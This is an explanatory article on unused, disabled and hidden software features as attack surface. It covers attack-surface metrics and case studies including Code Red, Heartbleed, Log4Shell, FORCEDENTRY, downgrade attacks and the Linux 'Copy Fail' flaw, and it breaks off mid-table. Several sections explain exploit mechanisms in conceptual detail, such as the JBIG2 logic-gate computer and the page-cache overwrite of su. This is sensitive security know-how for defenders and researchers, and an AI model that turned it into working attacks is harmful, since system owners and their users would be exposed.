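# Unused, disabled and hidden features as attack surface in computing systems

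## What an attack surface is, and the ways a feature can be dormant

A dormant feature is a function that a computing system contains but its owner does not use. Telephone exchanges, operating systems, processors and phones all contain them. Manufacturers build one product for many kinds of customer, and a function is hard to remove once it has shipped because somebody may depend on it. Dormant features matter for security because an attacker can use a function that responds even if the owner never does.

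An office printer with a built-in fax modem can still answer calls years after anyone in the office last sent a fax, if its telephone cable is still plugged in. The caller's machine sends an image, and software in the printer decodes it. If the decoder has a bug, a stranger with a telephone line can try to exploit it, and the printer is also connected to the office network.

### The basic terms

A system's *attack surface* is all the points where an unauthorized person can send it input, take data from it or make it act. In *Small Is Beautiful*, a talk about finding flaws for Google's Project Zero team, Natalie Silvanovich defines it more loosely as "basically everything that an attacker can manipulate". For the printer, that means the network connection, the USB socket, the front buttons, the settings page it serves to web browsers, and the fax line.

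A *vulnerability* is an error or weakness in the design, implementation or operation of a system. An *exploit* is the input or program an attacker uses to take advantage of a vulnerability. *Privilege* is what running code is permitted to read, change or control. A vulnerability in the fax decoder would do far more damage if the decoder had full control of the printer than if it could only write to the page memory.

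Howard, Pincus and Wing, in *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, start from that definition of a vulnerability and give it a mathematical form. They describe a system twice, once as its designers intended it and once as it actually is. Each description has a set of possible behaviours, meaning every sequence of states and actions that the system can go through. Vulnerabilities account for whatever remains after subtracting the intended set from the actual one:

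Vul = Beh(Actual) − Beh(Intend)

One example is a flaw in the Windows component that displayed web pages. The designers intended the component to display an object embedded in a page, but if the object was longer than 512 bytes, the component could instead run code hidden inside it.

The subtraction matters for dormant features because a system can contain an unintended state that no sequence of steps reaches. Howard and colleagues think this may not be too serious for now, but they warn that a later change to the system's actions could make that state reachable, so developers have to keep checking.

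A system can have a large attack surface without having any known vulnerabilities. In Silvanovich's account, the two are connected because every bug began as a feature. Any feature carries a risk of bugs, but an unused one carries that risk without giving users anything in return.

### Four questions that place a feature

A feature's status depends on whether it is present, whether it runs, who can make it run, and whether the owner uses it. A feature the owner uses carries ordinary risks. Features that are present but unused fall into five kinds, and the office printer could contain all of them.

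| Kind | Does it run? | Who can make it run? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enabled but unused | Yes, or it will process any input that arrives | Anyone who can send it input | The fax modem answers calls, although the office never faxes |
| Available on request | Not until something asks for it | Any program or remote party that asks, without a decision by the owner | A decoder for an old image format starts when a print job contains such an image |
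| Disabled | No: a setting, licence, fuse or missing interface prevents it | Whoever can remove or get around the block | The code for scanning to e-mail is in the printer, but it needs a paid licence key |
| Undocumented function | It may or may not | Whoever knows how to call it | A service menu opens on a key combination that the manual leaves out |
| Dead code | No | Nobody, in normal execution | Routines for a paper tray that this model lacks, which no other code calls |

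A fuse, in this context, is a tiny link on a chip that the manufacturer can burn through to fix a setting permanently.

The third question matters most to an attacker, who cares whether the code behind a feature is *reachable*, meaning that the attacker's input can cause it to run. Owners tend instead to think of a feature as on or off. The old image decoder in the table is idle almost every day, but anyone who can submit a print job can reach it.

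The kinds of dormancy overlap, and a feature can move from one to another. "Undocumented" describes what the owner could know about a function, so an undocumented function can also be running, disabled, or idle until a request arrives. An update or a new licence key can turn a disabled feature into a running one. Dormancy also depends on the owner, since a fax modem that one owner never uses is not dormant in a clinic that receives referrals by fax.

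### Hidden functions and backdoors

MITRE, a US non-profit, maintains the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of types of weakness in software and hardware. *CWE-912*, "Hidden Functionality", covers functions that are undocumented, outside the specification, and inaccessible to users and administrators through any obvious interface or command. Examples include deliberately malicious code, "Easter eggs" such as a concealed game, and developer shortcuts such as an account with a fixed password.

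One real case under the entry is a wireless access point whose manual described a web page as the only way to configure it. The device also had an undisclosed telnet server, a program that accepts typed commands over a network, which was active by default. Most owners didn't know about the server and so could not have used it. The function was therefore undocumented and, for those owners, also enabled but unused.

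A *backdoor* is a way into a system that somebody put there to be abused. A dormant feature need not have that purpose. The fixed-password account may exist to save the manufacturer's technicians a trip, and the Easter egg to amuse a programmer. MITRE gives malicious code a narrower entry of its own, CWE-506 ("Embedded Malicious Code"), under the general one. The distinction depends on intent, which an outsider usually cannot tell from the code, because an account for technicians and an account for spies accept a password in the same way. Hidden functions with no malicious purpose can still enlarge the attack surface, and the method MITRE suggests for finding them works whatever the motive was. Testers run the product, record which code executes, and closely inspect the code that did not.

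### Dead code and deactivated code

Code that never executes during testing may be there by accident or by design, and the aviation industry has separate terms for the two. DO-178C is the standard for certifying civil aircraft software. *Proposed revision of “6.26 Dead and Deactivated Code”* (Keaton, 2010), a working paper for an international standards group on weaknesses in programming languages, quotes the definitions from the previous edition, DO-178B. *Dead code* cannot execute in any operational configuration of the target computer and is not traceable to a requirement. *Deactivated code* is present by design. Either its developers never meant it to run, as with an unneeded part of an older component, or it runs only in certain configurations, selected by a hardware pin or a software option.

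DO-178C kept the distinction and tightened the rules. According to *DO-178C/ED-12C Versus DO178B/ED-12B* (2012), a comparison of the two editions, the older text dealt with deactivated code mainly during integration and when testers found code that their tests had not covered. The new definition makes explicit that deactivated code is intentional and traceable to requirements. Developers must now identify it during planning, design a mechanism that prevents its accidental activation, and develop it like the rest of the software. The one relaxation is that developers may work to a lower level of rigour or do less verification for code that is not supposed to run in any configuration. This is reasonable protection against accidents but weaker against an attacker, who is trying to start the code that has been tested least.

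In the table's terms, code that an option or a pin keeps from running is a disabled feature. Outside aviation the vocabulary is looser, and "dead code" commonly means any code that normal execution never reaches, whatever the reason for its presence. NASA's *Dead / Dormant Code and Safety Critical Software* treats dead and dormant code as fundamentally the same thing, and includes code that runs but whose result is never used. But elsewhere in its software handbook, NASA lists dead code and deactivated code as separate explanations for code that tests have not covered, alongside a missing requirement and a missing test.

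Keaton gives two reasons to count dead code as a risk. First, an intruder who already controls which instruction the processor executes next can use dead code as a "jump" target, making the processor run code that normal execution never enters. Second, code that a developer believes to be dead sometimes is not. Many languages allow several functions to share one name and select the one that best fits each call, so a function that the developer considers retired can still be called if it is the best fit.

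### Putting a number on it

MITRE's *CWE-1125*, "Excessive Attack Surface", applies to a product with an attack surface "whose quantitative measurement exceeds a desirable maximum", but MITRE does not set the maximum. According to MITRE, the measurement typically reflects the number of input and output points that an untrusted party can use, and a larger surface gives attackers more places to attack and developers more opportunities to introduce weaknesses. MITRE prohibits analysts from filing vulnerabilities under this entry because it considers the entry primarily a quality issue with no direct security implications.

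The best-known early attempt at measurement came from Microsoft. Product groups wanted to know how much more secure their next version would be than the current one, and Michael Howard, a security manager, found that neither his own group nor the academics he asked could answer. In *Fending Off Future Attacks by Reducing Attack Surface*, Howard (2003) settled for a narrower quantity he called "attackability", which is the number of features there are to attack, whether or not any of them has a flaw. He observed that banks will always attract robbers, but that this does not mean every bank has a way in.

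The calculation has three steps. First, an analyst reviews past vulnerabilities and notes the kind of entry point each attack used. For Windows, this produced 17 kinds, including open network sockets, services that run by default, services with full SYSTEM privileges, enabled guest accounts and files that anyone can change. Second, the analyst gives each kind a weight, from 0.1 for a low threat to 1.0 for a severe one. Third, the analyst counts the instances of each kind on a running machine, multiplies each count by its weight and adds the results.

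Howard and colleagues later published the weights. An open socket counts for 1.0. A service counts for 0.4, plus 0.8 if it runs by default and 0.9 if it runs with administrator privileges. Suppose a Windows machine has a fax service that starts by default, runs as an administrator and listens on one socket. The service adds 0.4 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 1.0 = 3.1 to the total. If the owner stops it from starting by default, the socket closes and the contribution falls to 1.3. If the owner disables it, the contribution is zero.

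Howard's results for seven configurations of Windows, from the most exposed to the least, were as follows.

| Configuration | Relative attack surface |
|---|---|
| Windows NT 4 (Service Pack 6a), Option Pack added | 597.9 |
| Windows 2000 | 348.9 |
| Windows NT 4 (Service Pack 6a) | 316.9 |
| Windows XP | 189.5 |
| Windows Server 2003, web server installed | 188.8 |
| Windows Server 2003 | 173.9 |
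| Windows XP, firewall on | 124.4 |

A default installation of Windows Server 2003 thus had about half the attack surface of Windows 2000. Installing the web server raised the 2003 score by only 14.9, whereas the Option Pack, which brought the web server to Windows NT 4, raised that system's score by 281. On Windows XP, turning on the firewall cut the score by about a third without removing any program, because a firewall limits who can reach the code.

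Howard cautioned that the score reflects exposure, not code quality, so a high score does not mean that the software has flaws. He also warned that a manufacturer could manipulate the score, for instance by putting many functions behind one point that the method counts once, and that scores are meaningful only when comparing similar products. Howard and colleagues criticized the method more strongly. They pointed out that it adds different units together when it sums sockets, accounts and files, and that two systems with opposite weaknesses can get the same total. The formula also does not connect a socket with the service behind it, so a socket opened by an administrator's program counts the same as one opened by an ordinary user's program.

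They offer modest evidence that the score tracks real security, and present it as a sanity check. They followed Microsoft's own checklists for hardening a web server and measured again, using a list enlarged to 20 kinds of attack point. The score of Windows NT 4 with the web server fell from 598.3 to 395.4, and that of Windows 2000 from 342.2 to 305.1. The scores were bound to fall somewhat, because the checklists include disabling services and deleting accounts, and the method counts both services and accounts. Stronger evidence is that machines hardened in this way escaped Code Red, a worm that spread by itself between Microsoft web servers in 2001.

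Howard's list depended on experts who remembered how people had attacked Windows before. Manadhata and Wing (2011), in *An Attack Surface Metric*, replaced it with a procedure that an analyst can apply to other software. They define the attack surface as the subset of a system's resources that an attacker can use to cause damage, and sort those resources into methods (the functions in the program), channels (such as sockets) and data (such as files). To find the relevant ones, the analyst looks for the points at which data enters the system from outside or leaves it. Each resource then contributes a ratio:

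contribution = damage potential ÷ effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privilege with which it runs, and the attacker's effort depends on the access rights needed to call it. Suppose full control of the machine is valued at 5, an administrator's login at 4 and anonymous access at 1. A method that runs with full control and that anyone can call contributes 5 ÷ 1 = 5. If only a logged-in administrator can call it, it contributes 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25. The analyst reports separate totals for methods, channels and data, which addresses the complaint about mixing units, although somebody still has to choose the values.

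Neither method counts a feature that is present but switched off. Howard and colleagues count services that are "installed, but not disabled" and leave out disabled accounts. In Manadhata and Wing's scheme, a function that no outside data can reach contributes nothing. Other approaches share this assumption. *Approximating Attack Surfaces with Stack Traces* (2015), which infers the attack surface from records of the functions that were active when software crashed, treats installation routines that stay on a machine after setup as an example of code unlikely to matter for security. This fits Howard's view that nobody can attack a feature that is not running, but the score holds only for the configuration the analyst measured. Howard and colleagues acknowledge that an owner who turns features on over time can end up with a system as insecure as one that shipped with everything enabled. The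 score also doesn't measure how hard it would be for someone other than the owner to turn those features on. A printer with a fax function that an administrator has switched off in a menu gets the same score as a printer that never had a fax modem.

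## Features that are switched on though nobody uses them

Features that are enabled but unused are the easiest dormant features to attack, because the attacker does not have to turn them on. The developer's default settings enable them on every machine whose owner has not changed those settings. Owners rarely notice, because they do not use these features themselves. Four well-known cases between 2001 and 2021 involved a web server, an encryption library, a logging library and a phone.

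### Code Red

Microsoft's web server, Internet Information Services (IIS), came with several add-ons that each handled particular kinds of file. One of them, idq.dll, supported an indexing service that let visitors search a website by keyword. It processed .idq search files and .ida scripts for managing the index. According to Microsoft's security bulletin *Unchecked Buffer in Index Server ISAPI Extension Could Enable Web Server Compromise* (2001), administrators rarely used the .ida scripts because Windows had a better tool for this.

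The installer added idq.dll whenever it installed IIS, whether or not the owner wanted site search. It also added the two file endings to the table IIS used to match requests to add-ons. Windows 2000 Server installed IIS by default, so a default server was exposed. Default installations of Windows NT 4.0 and of Windows 2000 Professional, the workstation edition, were not exposed, because the owner had to add IIS.

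Any visitor could reach the add-on by requesting an address with one of the two endings. IIS passed the request to idq.dll, which copied the address into a fixed-size space in memory without checking that it fitted. If the address was too long, the excess overwrote neighbouring memory, an error called a *buffer overrun*. An attacker who chose the excess carefully could make the server run code hidden in it.

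The overrun happened before idq.dll did any indexing, so the attack worked even if the indexing service was not running. A stopped service therefore did not mean that the feature was off. The overrun also happened before idq.dll checked whether the visitor had permission to manage the index. Because idq.dll ran as part of the operating system, a successful attacker gained complete control of the machine.

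Microsoft published the bulletin on June 18, 2001. The Code Red worm appeared on July 12 but spread slowly at first, because every infected machine generated the same supposedly random list of addresses to attack. A version without this mistake began to spread on July 19. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002) counted more than 359,000 computers infected in less than 14 hours. At its peak, the worm infected over 2,000 machines a minute. They found that the main victims were home users and small businesses, although most attention went to large corporations.

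GAO's *Information Security* (2001), testimony from the US Congress's audit office, collected reports of the disruption. The White House had to change the numerical address of its website, the Defense Department briefly shut down its public sites, and infections at FedEx delayed packages. The testimony cited an estimate from the firm Computer Economics that the cost, including lost productivity, was over $2.4 billion, though this figure is probably rough.

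Microsoft's patch added the missing check. Owners who could not install it could instead delete the two file endings from the table, which closed the route to idq.dll. But Windows restored both entries whenever the owner added or removed a Windows component through the Control Panel, so Microsoft still advised these owners to install the patch. Many machines stayed unprotected, and owners who did not know they were running a web server had little reason to patch it. The worm stopped spreading late in each month and started again at the beginning of the next. On August 1, more than six weeks after the bulletin, Moore and colleagues observed about 275,000 infected addresses by midnight.

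### Heartbleed

Secure websites encrypt their traffic with a protocol called TLS, and many use a free software library called OpenSSL to do it. OpenSSL 1.0.1, released in March 2012, added an extension called *heartbeat*. It lets either computer in a connection check that the other is still there by sending a short message and receiving a copy back.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, explains that the heartbeat extension was meant for DTLS, a variant of TLS that needed a way to keep track of sessions. Ordinary websites did not need it because they run TLS over TCP, a transport protocol that already does this. OpenSSL nevertheless included heartbeat by default, and administrators could switch it off only by rebuilding the library with a special option. Two days after the Heartbleed flaw became public, 60% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular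 websites still supported the extension.

A heartbeat request consists of one byte for the message type, two bytes that give the length of the payload, the payload itself, and at least 16 bytes of random padding. If the payload is the word "hello", a correct request gives a length of 5, and the server copies 5 bytes from its memory into the reply.

Now suppose an attacker sends the same word but states a length of 65,535, the largest number that two bytes can hold. OpenSSL did not compare the stated length with the size of the message that had arrived, so it copied 65,535 bytes, starting at the "h". The first 5 bytes were the payload and the next 16 were the padding. The remaining 65,514 were whatever the server happened to hold in the memory that followed:

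65,535 − 5 − 16 = 65,514

Those bytes could include passwords, other visitors' data, or the secret key the site used to prove its identity. US-CERT's *OpenSSL 'Heartbleed' vulnerability (CVE-2014-0160)*, a US government alert, warned that an attacker could repeat the request until it returned the secret they wanted.

Nobody had counted vulnerable sites before the disclosure on April 7, 2014, so Durumeric and colleagues estimated that between about 24% and 55% of encrypted sites had been vulnerable. The upper limit is based on the 60% of encrypted sites that supported heartbeat, 91% of which ran server software known to be affected. The lower limit is based on support for two newer versions of TLS, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeat. In a survey from before the disclosure, 32.6% of sites supported a newer version, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software.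 At least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable. Printers, security cameras and a sales system for pizza shops were also vulnerable.

Attack attempts began within a day of the disclosure and came from almost 700 sources. In traffic recorded at four sites, the researchers found no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw earlier. The direct thefts they could document were small. Twelve customers of a Bitcoin exchange lost coins worth about $6,500, which they later got back. Theft of a secret key would be harder to document.

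The repaired version of OpenSSL discards any request whose stated length exceeds the payload. OpenSSL (2014) told users who could not upgrade at once to rebuild the library without heartbeat. Google and Akamai, which learned of the flaw early, had begun turning the extension off on their servers before the announcement, which suggests that their services did not depend on it. Stolen keys still worked after the software was repaired. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable after two days, only 10% replaced their certificates (the files that vouch for a site's key) within a month, and 14% of the sites that did so kept the old key.

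Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have caught the missing check, but they trace Heartbleed to the decision to include a largely unnecessary extension and leave it on by default. The missing check made the heartbeat extension exploitable, but a site without the extension would have been safe from the bug however badly it was written.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free library, maintained by the Apache Software Foundation, that Java programs use to record events such as logins and errors. A feature called *lookups* replaced placeholders in text with current values, such as the version of Java. In 2013 the project added a lookup based on JNDI, a Java interface that fetches data and objects by name, including from other servers on a network. This let administrators load log settings from a central directory.

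Log4j performed lookups to fill in placeholders in its configuration files and, by default, in the messages it logged. Lookups in configuration files are fairly safe because administrators write those files. But logged messages often contain text from strangers, such as a name typed at a login prompt, a browser's description of itself, or a line of chat in a game. Many owners did not know they had Log4j because it came inside other products.

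An attacker could put a placeholder in such a text that named a server they controlled. When the program logged the text, Log4j contacted the server, and the reply could lead Java to load and run the attacker's code. Newer versions of Java blocked the most direct route, but attackers could get around the block by using code already in the application.

The flaw became public in December 2021 under the name Log4Shell and received the maximum severity score of 10. Attackers soon used it to install cryptocurrency miners, among other things. Log4j's maintainers first turned off lookups in messages by default. This left some configurations exposed, so the next version removed lookups in messages altogether and disabled JNDI by default.

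Log4Shell did not involve an error like the missing length checks behind Code Red and Heartbleed. Log4j filled in placeholders and JNDI fetched objects, as their developers had intended. The unintended behaviour, in Howard and colleagues' sense, came from combining the two and letting strangers supply the text. The maintainers therefore had to remove a function, whereas OpenSSL's developers could correct heartbeat and keep it.

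### FORCEDENTRY

JBIG2 is an image format from the late 1990s for scanned pages in pure black and white. Beer and Groß (2021), of Google's Project Zero, describe two ways it saves space. In the first, the encoder finds shapes that look alike, such as all the letter e's on a page, and stores only one of them, and the decoder draws it at every position. In the second, called *refinement*, the encoder also stores the differences between the shared shape and each original, so that the decoder can correct the copies pixel by pixel. Office scanners once used JBIG2 to make small PDF files. It later fell out of favour, partly because poor encoders swapped similar characters, changing the figures on scanned invoices.

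Apple's PDF software still contained a JBIG2 decoder taken from the open-source program Xpdf. Strangers could reach it through an unrelated feature of iMessage, Apple's messaging app, that made GIFs repeat endlessly. When a file with a name ending in .gif arrived, iMessage called a function whose name suggests that it only copied the file. The function actually decoded the image and redrew it, using a library that detected the format from the file's contents rather than its name, so a PDF with a name ending in .gif was still processed as a PDF.

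As a result, a sender could reach more than 20 image decoders, probably containing hundreds of thousands of lines of code, by giving a file the wrong name. The decoding happened before the message appeared on screen and outside BlastDoor, the *sandbox* (a restricted environment that limits the damage from an attack) where iMessage handles untrusted content. Groß (2020) had already reported that popular messengers exposed Apple's image decoders without any action by the user, and had found several vulnerabilities in those decoders.

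The JBIG2 decoder ran only when a file required it, but the route to it through iMessage was always on, because iMessage redrew every file labelled as a GIF. No device owner needed that route to read scanned documents.

NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells spyware to governments, used the route to install its product Pegasus. The attacker needed only the victim's phone number or Apple username, and sent a PDF with a name ending in .gif. The victim did not have to open anything, which makes this a "zero-click" attack. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group at the University of Toronto, found the exploit on a Saudi activist's phone and named it FORCEDENTRY. It believes that NSO had been using it since at least February 2021.

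#### How an image decoder became a computer

The attack began with a counting error. Before drawing a page, the decoder added up the number of shapes it would need and reserved memory for that many entries. It kept the total in a 32-bit counter, which restarts from zero after 4,294,967,295. If a file referred to 4,294,967,300 shapes, the counter would show 4, so the decoder would reserve space for 4 entries and then start to copy in more than four billion.

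Copying all the entries would have written more than 32 gigabytes and crashed the program. To avoid this, the attackers arranged the memory so that the first excess entries damaged the decoder's list of the file's contents, which soon stopped the copying. The last few entries copied overwrote part of the record describing the page being drawn, replacing the page's height with a huge number. The decoder used the height to keep its drawing inside the page, so drawing commands could now read and change memory far beyond the page.

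The attackers still had to find the data they wanted to change in memory, because its location differs from one run to the next. In a web browser, an attacker can do the searching and arithmetic in JavaScript, the programming language that web pages use. An image decoder reads a list of drawing commands once, from start to finish, and has no programming language for this work.

Refinement supplied the missing piece. To correct a copied shape, the decoder combines two sets of pixels with a simple logical operation. A black-and-white pixel is a single bit, 0 or 1. AND gives 1 if both bits are 1, and XOR gives 1 if the bits differ. Applying AND to two bits and then XOR with 1 to the result gives an operation called NAND:

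| A | B | A AND B | (A AND B) XOR 1 = NAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Engineers can build any digital circuit, including one that adds numbers, from NAND operations alone. The XOR of two bits gives the digit to write down, and their AND gives the digit to carry, so 1 + 1 gives 0, carry 1, which is binary for two. Repeating this for each column, including the carry from the previous one, adds numbers of any length.

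Because the page no longer had an effective edge, the decoder could apply these operations to memory outside the image as if it consisted of pixels. Beer and Groß found more than 70,000 commands in the file that together formed a small computer, with storage for intermediate results, a circuit that added 64-bit numbers and another that compared them. The attackers used it to search the phone's memory, calculate addresses and run the first steps of their escape from the sandbox around the decoding process. Operations meant for touching up scanned letters were sufficient for general computation once a bug removed the limit on where they applied.

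JBIG2's logical operations were harmless as long as the decoder confined them to the page, and the counting error would have been harder to exploit without them.

#### The repair

Apple fixed the counting error on September 13, 2021, and then changed the route that attackers had used to reach it. iOS 15.0, released a week later, moved all GIF decoding into BlastDoor, and an October update for the older iOS 14 restricted the formats that the exposed process would accept. Looping GIFs still worked in iMessage after both changes.

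Removing one route did not end attacks of this type. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) describes a later NSO attack that also came in an iMessage attachment and exploited another compressed image format, WebP. Project Zero first guessed that the attackers had again built a computer from image operations, but found that they had not. A decoder with a memory error can be worth attacking even if its features are poorly suited to computation.

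### A feature that 1% of owners use

In these four cases, hardly anyone needed the exposed function, at least where strangers could reach it. A harder case is a feature that the manufacturer enables for everyone but only 1% of owners use. A flaw in it exposes every owner, including the 99% who don't use it.

If only 10,000 of a million machine owners use a feature, turning it on by default exposes all one million machines for the benefit of those 10,000 owners. Leaving it off by default exposes about 10,000 machines, plus those whose owners turn it on without needing it. The 10,000 owners who use the feature then have to find a setting. If they can find it easily, leaving the feature off by default looks clearly better.

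Silvanovich gives a more extreme example from web browsers, an obscure JavaScript feature that determines what type of list a program gets back when it copies part of a specialized list. Among users of Chrome's test versions, 0.0015% of page loads used it, yet researchers had reported about 15 to 20 vulnerabilities connected with it across browsers. The low usage doesn't protect users, because the attacker supplies the page that uses the feature and only has to lure someone there.

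That figure measures page loads rather than people. It amounts to about one load in 67,000, so a person who opens 100 pages a day would meet the feature roughly once every 22 months if its use were spread evenly. A feature can be idle nearly all the time and still be of occasional use to most people. Whether it counts as dormant therefore depends on the period chosen as well as on whose use is considered.

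There are also reasons to leave a rare feature on. Some software companies have told Silvanovich that they will never turn off a feature that even one customer uses, which seems too strict when every other customer bears the risk. A better argument is that some features work only if both sender and recipient have them. If 1% of people send documents in an old format, the other 99% need a decoder to read them, so counting only the senders understates the use. Still, if a product has a hundred rare features, each used by a different 1% of owners, the average owner uses one and is exposed to attacks through all hundred. Turning them all off would make the average owner look for a setting once, however, and a manufacturer may reasonably fear the complaints.

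A feature left on by default can also harm people who could not have turned it off. Heartbleed leaked the passwords of website visitors, who had no say in how the site had built its copy of OpenSSL. Microsoft's *Government and Industry Groups Warn “Code Red” Internet Worm Ready for Serious Strike* (2001) warned that consumers could lose their connection if the worm's traffic overwhelmed their internet provider, even if their own machines were not infected. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (SDSC) quoted Moore as saying that the home and small-business machines that spread the worm were much less likely to have a professional administrator and put everyone at risk. The default setting therefore matters most for people who will never change it.

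Instead of switching a feature off, manufacturers can often limit which inputs reach it. Silvanovich found memory errors in an image decoder on the Samsung Galaxy S6 Edge. The phone needed the decoder only to display the mobile carrier's logo at startup, so every owner used it. But Samsung had put it into the general image system, where it also processed pictures from the internet. Silvanovich says the errors would not have been a security problem if Samsung had restricted the decoder to the logo, because anyone able to replace the logo file would already have had extensive control of the phone.

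## Features that start when an outsider asks for them

A web server can support an old encryption method for years without any visitor using it. While unused, the method takes up no processor time and leaves nothing in the logs, so an owner who lists everything running on the machine will not find it. But the server will start using it as soon as a visitor's computer requests it, without any decision by the owner.

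Attackers reach these features in two main ways. They can interfere when two computers negotiate which method to use, or they can run a program that makes the operating system load idle code from disk.

### Negotiating down to weak encryption

Before a browser and a website exchange encrypted data over TLS, they have to agree on how to encrypt it. The browser sends a list of the combinations of algorithms it supports, called *cipher suites*, and the server picks one. This lets old and new software work together, but it also gives server operators a reason to keep old suites for old browsers. The browser and server send these messages before they have agreed on any encryption, so an attacker on the network between them can change the messages and steer both sides to an obsolete suite, which is called a *downgrade attack*.

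In the 1990s, the US government restricted the export of strong encryption, so software companies added weak "export" cipher suites, which limited RSA keys to 512 bits and the keys that encrypted the data to 40 bits. The government lifted most of the restrictions around 2000, but the suites stayed in the software.

RSA is secure only if nobody can find the two prime numbers that the key's owner multiplied to make the public key. A 512-bit number has 155 decimal digits, and the 2,048-bit numbers that most websites used by 2015 have 617. Researchers publicly factored a 512-bit RSA number in 1999. By 2015, anyone could factor one within hours by renting about $100 worth of computer time.

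#### FREAK

Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues described the FREAK attack in *A Messy State of the Union* (2015). It works as follows:

1. The browser asks for ordinary RSA encryption, and the attacker replaces this request with one for export RSA.
2. A server that still supports export RSA replies with a temporary 512-bit key, which it signs with its long-term key.
3. The attacker edits the reply so that the server appears to have chosen ordinary RSA. The browser should reject the short key, but a bug in several TLS libraries, including OpenSSL and those of Apple and Microsoft, let it through.
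4. The browser uses the short key to encrypt the secret that will protect the session. An attacker who has factored the key recovers the secret and can read or change everything that follows.

The attack was practical because many servers created one temporary key at startup and used it until the next restart. Factoring the key takes hours and a connection starts in seconds, but an attacker could factor the key in advance.

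When the attack became public in March 2015, University of Michigan researchers scanned encrypted web servers and found that 26.3% of them accepted export RSA, as did 36.7% of those with certificates that browsers trusted. Almost no legitimate visitors would still have needed these suites.

#### Logjam

Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues published a similar attack, Logjam, two months later in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Logjam targets Diffie-Hellman, which lets two computers derive a shared secret from numbers they exchange in the open. The server chooses a large prime number for the calculation, and the export version limits this prime to 512 bits.

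Logjam exploited a weakness in TLS itself, whereas FREAK needed a bug in the browser. The server signs the Diffie-Hellman parameters it sends, but the signature does not cover the name of the cipher suite. An attacker could therefore request export Diffie-Hellman from the server and pass the signed reply to a browser that had asked for the ordinary version. To the browser, the reply looked the same as one from a server that had chosen a short prime.

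Most of the work in breaking Diffie-Hellman depends only on the prime, so an attacker can do it once and reuse the result. Adrian and colleagues spent about a week on the most common 512-bit prime, after which they could break an individual connection in about a minute. They found that 8.4% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular accepted export Diffie-Hellman, and that 82% of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. A single week of computation therefore put about 7% of the sites within reach:

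8.4% × 0.82 ≈ 6.9%

#### POODLE

POODLE, which Möller, Duong and Kotowicz of Google published in 2014, exploited a cruder form of negotiation. If a connection failed, browsers of the time tried again with an older version of the protocol, because some faulty servers could not handle new ones. An attacker only had to block connections that used newer versions until the browser fell back to SSL 3.0, the 1996 predecessor of TLS. A flaw in how SSL 3.0 checks padding then let the attacker recover a secret, such as the cookie that keeps a user logged in, with an average of about 256 requests per byte.

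#### Who pays for compatibility

A downgrade attack can make an old cipher suite a risk to visitors whose browsers support better ones, because the attacker may be able to force those browsers to use it. This weakens the usual argument for keeping the suite, which is that it helps visitors with old browsers and doesn't harm anyone else, since modern browsers will choose something better.

Either the site or the browser could block FREAK and the export version of Logjam without the other changing. The site had to remove its export cipher suites, or the browser had to refuse short keys.

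### Loading code on request

The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, controls the hardware and what every other program may do, so a bug in it can let an attacker take over the whole machine. Linux divides much of its kernel into *modules*, pieces of code that stay on disk until they are needed. This saves memory and lets one Linux *distribution* (a packaged version of the system, such as Ubuntu) support thousands of devices and protocols.

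A program often needs no special privileges to make the kernel load a module. In a post to oss-security, a mailing list about flaws in open-source software, Malik (2026) outlined how this works for encryption. The program opens a type of connection called an AF_ALG socket and names an algorithm, and the kernel prepares the algorithm, loading a module if necessary. An administrator who listed the loaded modules beforehand might not have seen this code, even though every user of the machine could reach it.

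### Copy Fail

AF_ALG is an interface that lets ordinary programs use the encryption code in the Linux kernel. Developers added it in 2010 to give programs access to *accelerators*, hardware that speeds up encryption. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *User Space Interface*, few systems benefited, and the interface also exposed every encryption algorithm in the kernel, including some that make sense only as internal parts of others.

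Most programs do not need AF_ALG because they encrypt data with libraries such as OpenSSL, which run without the kernel's privileges. In *blocking algif_aead side effects?* (2026), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, a reader called mussell searched the source code of everything installed on one computer and found only six packages with code to open an AF_ALG socket. As far as mussell knew, only one program, which runs Bluetooth mesh networks, used the part of AF_ALG that contained the flaw known as Copy Fail.

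#### How four bytes give control of the machine

When Linux reads a file, it keeps a copy of its contents in memory, in the *page cache*. Any program that later reads or runs the file gets this copy. So changing the cached copy has the same effect as changing the file, until the kernel discards the copy or the machine restarts.

Users can read many files that they don't have permission to change. One is su, a program for switching to another account. It has to run with the privileges of root, the account that controls the machine, no matter who starts it. Anyone who can alter the cached copy of su can therefore run their own code as root.

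*Copy Fail* (Im, 2026), the discoverers' account, explains how AF_ALG made such a change possible. Through a technique called *zero-copy*, a program could save time by giving AF_ALG a reference to a file's cached pages instead of a copy of the data. The kernel was only supposed to read those pages.

The flaw is in a type of decryption that also checks whether anyone has tampered with the message. Its input consists of a header, the encrypted data and a *tag* used for the check. After a change in 2017, the kernel copied the header and the encrypted data into an output area in the program's own memory. It attached the tag's original pages to the end of the output area instead of copying the tag. If the input came from a file, the kernel could write to that file's cached pages.

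This was unsafe because an algorithm called authencesn wrote outside its own part of the output area. The algorithm serves IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic, and has to rearrange the two halves of a 64-bit message number before it checks the tag. It used the output area as scratch space and wrote 4 bytes past the end of the result. In a request through AF_ALG, those bytes landed in the cached copy of the file.

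The attacker could choose the file, the position and the value of the 4 bytes. The check then failed because the tag was fake, and the kernel returned an error without restoring the old bytes. By repeating the request, the attacker could replace as much of su as needed. Inserting 200 bytes of code, for example, would take 50 requests. Running su would then execute that code as root.

The flaw developed over six years:

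| Year | Change | Where authencesn's scratch data went |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Developers add authencesn for IPsec | Memory that only the kernel's own IPsec code used |
| 2015 | AF_ALG adds this type of decryption and accepts references to cached pages for it | The requesting program's own memory |
| 2017 | An optimization attaches the tag's pages to the output area | The cached copy of a file |

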